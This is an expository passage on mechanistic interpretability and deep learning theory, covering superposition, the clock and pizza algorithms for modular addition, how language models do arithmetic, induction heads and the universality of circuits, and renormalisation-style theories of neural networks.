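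Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest requires only that the activations contain some information about the feature. Higher levels require that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the claimed way. The highest requires the account to predict how changes it was not fitted to affect both the inside of the network and its output, which comes close to requiring a shared counterfactual pattern. Researchers who strengthen a latent and see a language model write more about bridges have evidence that the direction affects the output, but they have not shown that the model would have given bridges a less crowded direction if bridges had been a more common subject.

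### Evidence against the picture

Polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and stores two features at right angles, one along each unit. If both directions rotate by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features, but the features still do not interfere. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions work showing that polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally, from noise or from training that favours sparse activations. A polysemantic neuron in a language model is therefore not enough to show that the model stores more features than it has dimensions.

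Some networks may not need superposition. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) studies a transformer that forecasts time series, and replaces one layer's activations with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders of different sizes. If the layer relied heavily on superposition, an autoencoder with a dictionary four times the layer's width should preserve the forecasts much better than one with a dictionary half the layer's width. The study also multiplies the ten most active latents by five to see whether the forecasts change. The conclusion in its title is about forecasting, not language, and it does not necessarily contradict the toy model, which predicts no superposition when features are few or common. Testing whether superposition depends on sparsity would require a separate measure of how often the features occur.

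A prediction about adversarial training has been less successful. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer, and adversarial training teaches it to resist them. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence linking such examples to superposition. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the hypothesis implies that adversarial training should always reduce superposition. The study estimates how many neurons a network would need to carry its features without interference. It finds that adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was demanding relative to the network's size, but could lead the network to represent more features when the task was simple. The study tests a counterfactual by changing the training and measuring the result, but it does not change how sparse the features are.

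The assumption that features are directions may not hold for every feature. Elhage and colleagues could not find a definition of "feature" that satisfied them. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They also discuss features with more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, so a network might represent them as points on a circle rather than as seven separate directions. Researchers could then count seven features or one, and whether a layer stores more features than it has dimensions could depend on that choice.

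At present, the toy model is best seen as a how-possibly explanation of polysemantic neurons in language models. It shows that training can produce superposition when a model combines sparse features, a narrow layer and a nonlinear function such as ReLU. We can tell from a language model's design that it has narrow layers and nonlinear functions. It is much harder to establish whether its features are sparse and whether that sparsity is why they overlap, because we would need to know what the features are.

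Ziming Liu, who worked on the scaling study, recommends moving from a toy model to a real one by changing one thing at a time, for instance by keeping the complex network and simplifying the data. For superposition, this could mean training a full transformer on artificial text with known features, then making all those features rarer together. The toy model predicts that the transformer would then store more of them in overlapping directions. Natural text does not allow such a clean test because nobody can make all its features rarer at once.

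## Do small and large networks learn the same algorithms?

Small and large networks are easier to compare on arithmetic than on natural text, because sums are easy to check and nobody has a list of the features in natural text. Two networks can be alike in three ways. They behave alike if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They use the same algorithm if they also go through the same intermediate steps. They respond alike to intervention if a change inside one, such as deleting some of its activations, affects its output in the same way as the corresponding change inside the other. Researchers usually have to intervene to find out which algorithm a network uses, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs.

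### Addition on a circle

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number P, so 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and keeping the rest for testing. The network soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on the test pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

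Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations what the network had learned. It places every number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number n sits at an angle of 360 × kn/P degrees. The network combines the positions of a and b to get the position of a + b, and then gives each candidate answer c a score close to

Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P),

where the sum runs over the frequencies k that the network uses and α_k is the weight of each. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

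Take P = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, with all weights equal to 1. On the circle with frequency 1, the number 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206 degrees. The two angles add up to 463 degrees, which is 103 degrees after a full turn, and that is where 2 sits. The seven candidates get these scores:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 only | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
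| Frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency widens the gap because it puts the numbers in a different order round a second circle: 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The closest wrong answers on the first circle, 1 and 3, are no longer next to 2. With 113 numbers, a single circle would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so extra circles help a great deal. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

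This formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. A good fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues used ablations, which remove part of a network's activity to see what depends on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. After they deleted the ten directions in the activations from which the network reads the sines and cosines of these frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

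The same measurements explain the delay. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples. Over the next 8,000, the circles gradually took shape, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. Accuracy rose suddenly when the network lost those answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and so favours the circles, since they need smaller weights than memorisation. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

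### The clock and the pizza

Other small networks solve the problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant. Both placed the numbers on circles. The standard transformer then added the angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method now called the clock algorithm. The constant-attention one used the pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between a and b and works out which slice of the circle it falls in.

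The halfway point is close to the centre if a and b are on nearly opposite sides, and its slice is then hard to tell. The pizza's scores on a circle of frequency k are therefore the clock's scores multiplied by

|cos(πk(a − b)/P)|.

With P = 7, the sums 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2. On the circle with frequency 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other. For each sum, the pizza scales the wrong answers' scores by the same factor, so 2 still scores highest, but by a much smaller margin for 6 + 3.

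Zhong and colleagues told the two algorithms apart in several ways. When they kept only one circle of the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. This reduced network got 33 per cent of sums right, and none at certain differences between a and b. When they reduced the standard transformer in the same way, its accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the pizza network got 91 per cent of sums right and the clock network got all of them right.

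These two networks gave the same answers before the intervention, so someone who had seen only their outputs could not have predicted how differently they would respond to it. Which algorithm a network learns is also sensitive to its design. When Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and the strength of attention, they found abrupt switches from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used neither.

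### How much do small networks have in common?

Interpretability researchers use "universality" much more loosely than physicists do, to mean the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all networks that are trained in similar ways, whereas under weak universality, networks follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways.

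Chughtai and colleagues tested this on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In one task, the network is given two of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects and must find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. They proposed a general algorithm that turns each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the clock is a special case. Networks trained on different groups consistently used the general algorithm. But several sets of matrices work for each group, and which sets a network learned, how many, and in what order varied with its random starting weights. Chughtai and colleagues took this as strong evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

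Other results fit this verdict. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) reports the circle method in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, and confirms by changing the weights that the frequencies matter. *Assign and Add* (2026) finds the method in the second layer of a transformer that first has to look up the values of variables. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The paper nonetheless proposes a single abstract algorithm behind the variants. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) finds that the task also matters, since modular multiplication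 often leaves a different mathematical signature in the weights than addition does.

Even two clock networks can respond differently to the same intervention. Deleting frequency 14 would severely impair the network that Nanda and colleagues studied but would not affect one that uses other frequencies. The fair comparison is to delete the most heavily used frequency in each, so here too, researchers have to choose a translation between the two systems before comparing them. When P is a prime number, no frequency is special, because renaming the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studies networks that do modular arithmetic in two invented languages, and finds that in each language a few frequencies are both necessary and sufficient for good performance. The paper notes that this does not show that the two languages share the same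 frequencies or complete circuits.

### What language models do with ordinary sums

Language models do ordinary addition more often than addition modulo 113. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively. They represent each number by its position along a straight line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a shape like a helix.

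For 57 + 68, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit. 57 is at 252 degrees, along with every other number ending in 7, and 68 is at 288. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. The circle with period 100 gives the last two digits, 25, and the line distinguishes 125 from 25.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching, which replaces some of a model's activations during one sum with activations from another. In GPT-J, copying all of a number's activations at the best layer raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34 units. Copying only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and copying a fit with as many terms that used powers of the number instead of circles raised it by 3.09. The helix did less well on tasks such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.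 In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 mostly built a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turned it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods the models use. This is a serious gap, because the clock and pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles and differ in that step. The experiments are good evidence that the models use circles to add, but not that they use the clock algorithm.

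Other studies describe the same ability differently. A blog review of Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports features that work like entries in a look-up table. One is active when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and favours answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, such a feature would favour 95, but also 85 and 105, so something else has to supply the other digits. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token. It also describes a 2024 study in which some layers estimated the size of the answer while others did modular arithmetic.

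### Six months after August

Modular questions, such as which month is six months after August, test the toy pattern most directly. Language models represent the months on a circle, so a natural guess is that they add months the way a small network adds modulo 12. August would be at 240 degrees, and adding six months would turn it by 180 degrees to 60 degrees, the position of February.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it instead computes the ordinary sum 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. They patched activations from the middle of the model between month questions and ordinary sums. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer February to questions about other months. Activations from the August question made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, to unrelated sums.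 Patching from months to sums produced the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases and never produced a month. The answer's position on the circle of months only appeared several layers after the model had combined the inputs, so the model could not have used the circle to add them.

The patches also showed that the model sometimes computed the right sum but gave the wrong answer. Asked for the month twenty months after October, it could correctly compute 30 and still name the wrong month. The correct sum was present in 63 per cent of patches from month questions that the model got wrong. Feucht and colleagues also found that the model could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, which suggests that its errors come from converting the sum into an answer rather than from the addition.

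The addition itself has more in common with the small networks. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in one layer, that are involved in sums of plain numbers. They include nearly all the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays or hours. Deleting the 28 cut the accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas deleting all the other neurons in that layer left it at 86 per cent. The 28 fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points to the sum on the circle with that period. Deleting the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity. The P = 7 network would respond similarly if it lost its second frequency, since the gap between the right answer and its closest rivals would narrow.

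Some of these neurons are a little like a look-up table. One with period 5 responds most when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. It multiplies a signal about the first number by a signal about the second, which the design of Llama's layers makes easy. The look-up table could therefore describe the individual neurons of a mechanism that the circle describes as a whole. But nobody has shown this for Claude, and Feucht and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold beyond Llama-3.1-8B.

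A researcher who knew only the small networks would have predicted the right kind of representation in large models but the wrong algorithm. Like the small networks, large models place numbers on circles, have neurons that specialise in one period, and sum over several periods to sharpen the answer. The choice of periods is arbitrary in the small networks, while in language models the periods of 2, 5 and 10 match the way people write numbers. The direct modular method does not recur in large models, at least for months, weekdays and hours in Llama.

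### Circles that do nothing

Periodic patterns are also easier to find than a mechanism that uses them. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the vectors that language models first use to represent the numbers 0 to 999. These vectors varied with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system tested, including transformers, networks of quite different designs, and word lists from before large language models. A count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no network, showed the same periods.

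They then tested whether a simple linear classifier could read a number's remainder after division from its vector. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and scored the classifier from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). On a transformer's vectors, it scored 96 for division by 2 (odd or even) and 85 for division by 10 (the last digit). On the vectors of an LSTM, an older kind of network, it did no better than guessing, although those vectors varied more strongly with period 10 than the transformer's.

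This can happen with a simple code that halves a number, rounds down, multiplies by 5, and adds 10 if the number was odd. The codes jump up and down with period 2, which a mathematical analysis would clearly detect. But 197 and 200 both get the code 500, so the code alone does not determine whether a number is odd. Fu and colleagues prove in general that the periodic pattern is necessary but not sufficient for reading off remainders in this way. When they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how common each number was, a transformer still learned the periodic pattern, but the classifier could no longer find remainders in it. Two networks can therefore share this pattern for reasons unrelated to how they add.

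### Copying what came next last time

Induction heads are a more encouraging case. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and later uses "Captain" again. A good guess for the next word is "Okafor", even if that name never appeared in the training data. Transformers can make this guess with two attention heads. Each head is a part of an attention layer that selects which earlier positions to take information from.

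In the simplest version, a two-layer transformer, a previous-token head in the first layer adds information about the preceding word to each position, so the position of "Okafor" carries a record of "Captain". At the later "Captain", an induction head in the second layer finds the position with the matching record and copies "Okafor" into the prediction. A single layer could not do it this way, because the record would not yet exist when the induction head needed it.

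Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) looked for induction heads in transformers of many sizes. They proposed that these heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only models and correlational for larger models that also had MLP layers. The large models had heads that behaved like induction heads, but it was less certain how removing them would affect in-context learning.

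*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) reviews this and later work. Heads that fit the definition of an induction head appear in models of various sizes, follow similar paths during training, and tend to sit at similar relative depths. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that several other circuits also developed at similar points in training across models of different sizes. But researchers still disagree about how far induction heads are directly responsible for in-context learning (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025, cited in Trott, 2025).

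Trott suggests that induction heads generalise well because their function concerns the token sequence itself, which every language model has to predict, rather than a concept that people brought to the model. This also helps explain the contrast with modular addition, because a two-layer model trained on ordinary text has the same task as a large one, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained their network on a task that Llama rarely performs.

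### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Trott's main question is what it means for two networks to have the same circuit. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the fifth head of one network to match the fifth head of another. Drawing on how neuroscientists classify cells, Trott proposes five axes along which a claim about one network might hold for others:

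- Functional: components with the same function exist in both networks.
- Developmental: they emerge at similar points in training.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with a previous-token head.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

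Trott thinks two circuits must at least match on the functional axis, and that this is probably the only match strictly required. Matches on the other axes add confidence. But none of the axes is explicitly about the algorithm. The clock and pizza networks both add numbers and represent them on circles, so they would match in function and partly in configuration, even though they use different algorithms.

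Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes by measuring "1-back" attention, the average share of a head's attention that goes from each token to the one just before it. The models were Pythia networks of four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Trott ran all 36 models on sentences from ten English stories, using copies of each saved at 16 points in training.

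Strong 1-back attention emerged at nearly the same point in all four sizes, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to each model's highest score at each step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed 1-back attention slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. The curves of different sizes were more similar when both models were large.

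The heads' position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some versions and in layer 4 in others. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers attended less to the previous token on average. Trott describes the heads' timing as systematic, but not their position.

The agreement in timing is a weaker result than it seems from the correlation of 0.95, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly if they rise at roughly the same time. The models also shared their training data and much of their training procedure, so the timing may depend on these and could differ in another family of models.

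Trott answers several objections to the project. One is that interpretability may only aim to describe particular models, so its findings need not generalise. Trott replies that researchers do seem to look for general circuits, and that their work would be much harder if they had to study every model separately. Another objection is that automatic tools may soon find the circuits in any new model. Trott thinks researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences they found. In practice, most large models cannot be included in tests of whether circuits generalise, because few developers release versions of a model with different random starting points or copies saved during training.

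Trott chose a simple kind of head and closely related models because a general theory would be unlikely to succeed if claims failed to carry over even between these. The experiment measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. Showing that the heads have the same function would require disabling them in models of each size and comparing the damage to predictions.

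## Has a universality class been derived for neural networks?

Trott measured a regularity in when attention heads form, but the measurement doesn't show why the regularity holds or which other models share it. When physicists place an alloy in a universality class, they can cite a derivation showing that most of the alloy's details do not affect its critical exponents. Theorists have produced comparable derivations for several kinds of simplified network. None covers a trained transformer, and some leave out what interpretability researchers want to explain.

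### More weights than examples

One derivation addresses the puzzle of why large networks often predict new examples well. A model with more adjustable weights than training examples can fit the training examples perfectly in infinitely many ways, many of which would predict new examples badly. In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024; published in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* in 2026), Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan study ridge regression, a model simple enough to solve.

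Ridge regression predicts a number from d inputs by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. It finds the weights from n examples by minimising the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty λ, called the ridge, pulls the weights towards zero. With unlimited data and independent inputs of variance 1, the model learns each true weight multiplied by 1/(1 + λ), so a ridge of 1 halves the weights.

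With limited data, inputs that are really independent look correlated by chance. Atanasov and colleagues show that if d and n are both large, these chance correlations have the same effect on the average learned weights as replacing λ with a larger value κ. With γ for the ratio d/n,

κ = λ + γκ/(1 + κ).

Suppose there are twice as many inputs as examples, so γ is 2, and the ridge shrinks to zero. Then κ approaches 1, and the model learns on average half of each true weight, even though the penalty is vanishingly small. In this limit, ridge regression selects the perfect fit with the smallest weights. If the data contain no noise, this fit recovers only the part of the true weights that lies along the n directions the examples cover. These random directions cover half of the 2n-dimensional space, so the model recovers half of each weight on average.

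The formulas also give the average error on new examples. In the following table there is no ridge, the squares of the true weights add up to 1, and the training outcomes include noise with a variance of 0.25. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

| Inputs per example (γ) | κ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.59 |
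| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.93 |

The error grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and falls again beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. Near the peak, the model has barely enough weights to fit the noise and has to make some of them very large. With more weights, it can fit the noise using smaller ones. This explains why having too many weights need not be disastrous, but it doesn't explain why larger models are often better. In the table, the model with half as many inputs as examples does best, and the one with ten times as many does little better than always predicting zero.

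The results are more encouraging if the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, as real data usually do. The model then learns the directions whose variance is well above κ and mostly ignores those well below it. If the variance of the kth direction falls faster than 1/k, adding more directions eventually makes almost no difference to κ, so the total number of weights stops mattering. Suppose the variance falls as 1/k^1.5, the true weights are about equally large in every direction, and there is no noise or ridge. The error then falls as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of examples halves it. This is a power law like those observed in large networks.

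The theory is also easy to test, because κ can be estimated from the training data alone. The squared error on new outcomes should be (κ/λ)² times the squared error on the training examples. With λ at 0.1 and γ at 2, κ is about 1.18, so the squared error should be about 140 times larger on new outcomes.

Atanasov and colleagues call the change from λ to κ renormalisation because it absorbs random detail into a single parameter. It shows that many details are irrelevant, using properties that people can check in the data, but it does not sort models into classes by the fixed points they flow to, as physicists do with magnets.

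The derivation requires a model that weights a fixed set of features, whereas a trained transformer constructs its own. In Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better*, Pehlevan suggests that the same mechanism may explain why neural networks avoid overfitting. For now, this is a how-possibly explanation. In the same article, Zavatone-Veth makes the more defensible suggestion of using the model as a baseline to find out which aspects of learning are generic and which depend on the details of a particular network. It is also unclear whether language models are past the peak, since the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and the largest has only 12 billion parameters.

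### Can Gaussian data stand in for real data?

The formula for κ assumes that the inputs have a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Real data don't, but this may not matter. According to a principle called Gaussian equivalence, theorists can replace real data with Gaussian data that have the same averages and covariances and still calculate the errors correctly. The idea is similar to the central limit theorem, since each prediction adds up so many inputs that other details of their distribution tend to have little effect.

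Atanasov and colleagues use Gaussian equivalence to extend their results to kernel regression, which applies ridge regression to a fixed set of nonlinear functions of the inputs. Mathematicians have proved Gaussian equivalence for some combinations of data and functions. In the simplest case, the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and the similarity between two inputs depends only on the angle between them. Atanasov and colleagues say it isn't obvious when Gaussian equivalence holds for kernel methods in general, and that it can fail when the data have few dimensions.

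The replacement can lose dependence between variables. For example, let x be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let z = x² − 1. In the original data, x determines z exactly, but their covariance is zero because the contributions from positive and negative values of x cancel out. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so x would not help predict z in the replacement data.

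*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) describes failures with and without clustered data. If the data come from several Gaussian clusters, a single Gaussian with the same covariance gives the wrong error when the clusters have different spreads or when the rule to be learned is correlated with the data. The paper also considers random-feature models, networks in which only the last layer learns, as their size and the amount of data grow with the square of the number of inputs. Gaussian equivalence fails in these models if the outcome depends on only a few directions in the data, even when the inputs are Gaussian.

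Text probably causes both problems. It falls into clusters, such as languages and subjects, and the next word often depends on a few earlier ones.

### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

Some neural networks turn into kernel regression as they become infinitely wide. For example, suppose training has to change the output of a network with one hidden layer of N units by 1, with every unit contributing equally. If the network divides the sum of the units' contributions by √N, each contribution only has to change by 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units and 0.001 for a million. As N goes to infinity, the change in each unit shrinks to zero, but the output still changes by 1. If the network divides by N instead, every contribution has to change by 1, however many units there are.

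In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call these two regimes lazy and rich. In the lazy regime, also called the kernel limit, the hidden units keep their random starting features and training only changes how the network combines them. For squared errors and small training steps, the result is kernel regression, so theorists can calculate how well the network will generalise. In the rich regime, training also changes the features.

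Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered a large family of ways to scale a network's weights and learning rate (the size of each training step) with its width. They proved that every stable, nontrivial choice leads to one of these two kinds of limit. They also calculated a feature-learning limit for Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word by predicting which words occur near one another, and for recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the feature-learning limit did better than the kernel limit, and ordinary networks came closer to the feature-learning limit as they got wider.

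Word2Vec shows how an idealisation can remove what it is meant to explain. People who study Word2Vec often want to know why words with similar meanings get similar vectors. In the kernel limit, the vectors stay at their random starting values, so there is no similarity to explain. The limit also removes the circles on which small networks place numbers for modular addition, because networks learn those circles during training. A theorist could still use the kernel limit to explain how error falls as data grows, if the real network's features hardly change.

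Finite networks can also be lazy. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a "student" network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a "teacher" with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, but the student's error still fell. Measuring only the error would therefore not have shown whether the student had found the teacher's features.

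The infinite magnet in physics is less troublesome because ever larger samples of the same material approach a single limit. A wide network approaches one limit or the other depending on how its designers scale it, so a language model's great width alone is not enough to tell which idealisation suits it. The suitable idealisation may also change over a model's lifetime, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, is nearly lazy.

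Feature-learning limits have proved useful for real transformers. Under the usual scaling, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider. Under a scaling derived from the feature-learning limit, experiments on Wikipedia text show that it stays almost constant. Engineers can therefore find a good learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. The narrow and wide models share a counterfactual pattern, and the theory gives a reason to expect this. But the theory describes the limit of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain how well the method works at practical widths. There are also two limits for depth, which lead transformers to different solutions, and it is not yet clear which matters more.

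Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet proved it or even stated it precisely. Even a limit in which features change can remove what a researcher wants to explain. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, for example, no features would need to overlap if the width became infinite while the number of features stayed fixed. Theorists can avoid this by letting the number of features grow with the width, as d and n grow together in the ridge calculation.

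### Which activation functions behave alike?

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021) study how signals change as they pass through many layers. They treat each layer as a step of coarse-graining, and sort activation functions (the rules that units apply to their summed inputs, such as ReLU) into universality classes.

A simple case is a wide network with random weights and no biases, in which the variance of each weight is C divided by the width. Let K be the average squared input to the units in a layer. ReLU replaces the negative inputs with zero, which halves the average square, so K is multiplied by C/2 at each layer. If C is 2, K stays the same. If C is 1.8, K falls to about 0.5 per cent of its original value after 50 layers, and if C is 2.2, it grows 117-fold. Very deep networks are hard to train if their signals vanish or explode, so C = 2 is analogous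 to a critical temperature.

ReLU is scale-invariant, which means that doubling any input doubles the output. All such functions behave the same way, but their critical values of C can differ. For example, a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.1 has a critical value of about 1.98.

Functions that flatten out or bend back behave differently. When C is 1 and signals are small, each layer lowers K by about 2K² for tanh and about K² for sine. After many layers, K is therefore about 1/(2 × depth) for tanh and 1/depth for sine, almost regardless of its starting value. The two functions share an exponent but have different coefficients, much as magnets on different grids share an exponent but have different critical temperatures.

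This resembles renormalisation in physics more closely than the ridge calculation does, because the same step repeats and most of the initial detail disappears. A function's class is also easy to check, since its formula is known before training. However, the classification concerns signals in a network with random weights. It helps explain why some deep networks can be trained and others can't, but not what they learn.

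Transformers also differ from these plain stacks of layers. GPT-2 and Pythia use the activation function GELU, which is not scale-invariant. Doubling its input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from 0.84 to 1.95. Transformers also have normalisation layers, which reset the size of the signals, and connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. The calculation for a plain ReLU network therefore does not apply to them directly.

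### Relevant and irrelevant terms after training

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, apply renormalisation to trained networks and include the rescaling step that many earlier attempts left out. They begin with the kernel limit, in which a network's output is a combination of fixed patterns called modes. The strengths of the modes follow a power law, and more data lets the network learn weaker modes. If the strength of the kth mode falls as 1/k², for instance, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of modes the network can learn.

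They then add a small nonlinear correction, which could represent a finite width or a change in how training measures error. They remove the weakest modes, rescale the rest, and work out whether the correction becomes more or less important. In the networks they analyse, its effect dies away as the dataset grows, provided the function being learned is not too concentrated in the weak modes. Networks with different corrections of this sort therefore approach the same learning curve, which shows how error falls with more data.

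This result is the closest of these to a strict universality class, because it includes a fixed point and a test for which changes are irrelevant. But the fixed point is the kernel limit, and the derivation covers only networks close to it. The shared learning curve is therefore no reason to expect such networks to learn the same circuits, and a transformer with induction heads is probably well outside the theory's range.

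Peraza Coppola and colleagues also point out that "scale" has no precise, agreed definition for data or neural networks. In a magnet, distance determines which spins to average together first. They used the strength of the modes instead, which is reasonable for a kernel but has no obvious counterpart for the steps of an algorithm.

### The case for a physics of neural networks

Simon and colleagues think that results like these are the start of a science they call learning mechanics. It would predict aggregate quantities, such as a network's error, from the architecture, the data and the training method. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to help each other. For instance, theorists could work out when features are directions in a network's activations, as interpretability researchers often assume they are.

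One reason for optimism is that researchers know the exact rules by which a network learns and can measure every weight as it changes. Another is that some mathematical results already apply to parts of real architectures. The idea can be seen in a tiny network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. When it is trained with infinitely small steps, a changes in proportion to b, and b changes in the same proportion to a, so a² − b² stays constant. Simon and colleagues report that symmetries in ReLU, normalisation and attention layers lead to similar conserved quantities, which ordinary training changes only slightly and predictably.

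Image generators are a closer parallel to the lattice gas. Diffusion models produce images by gradually removing noise, and Simon and colleagues describe models with quite different designs that turn the same noise into nearly identical images. Theorists have made accurate quantitative predictions about such models by assuming that they favour local information and adapt to geometric structure. As with the lattice gas, a few general properties account for much of their behaviour. But this evidence concerns images, and words in a text can depend on others thousands of words away.

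Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the best-understood solvable models are linear in either their inputs or their weights, while real networks are linear in neither. They also acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in realistic settings. One of their open questions is what the "representation universality classes" of large models are, and they note that the answer depends on how researchers measure similarity.

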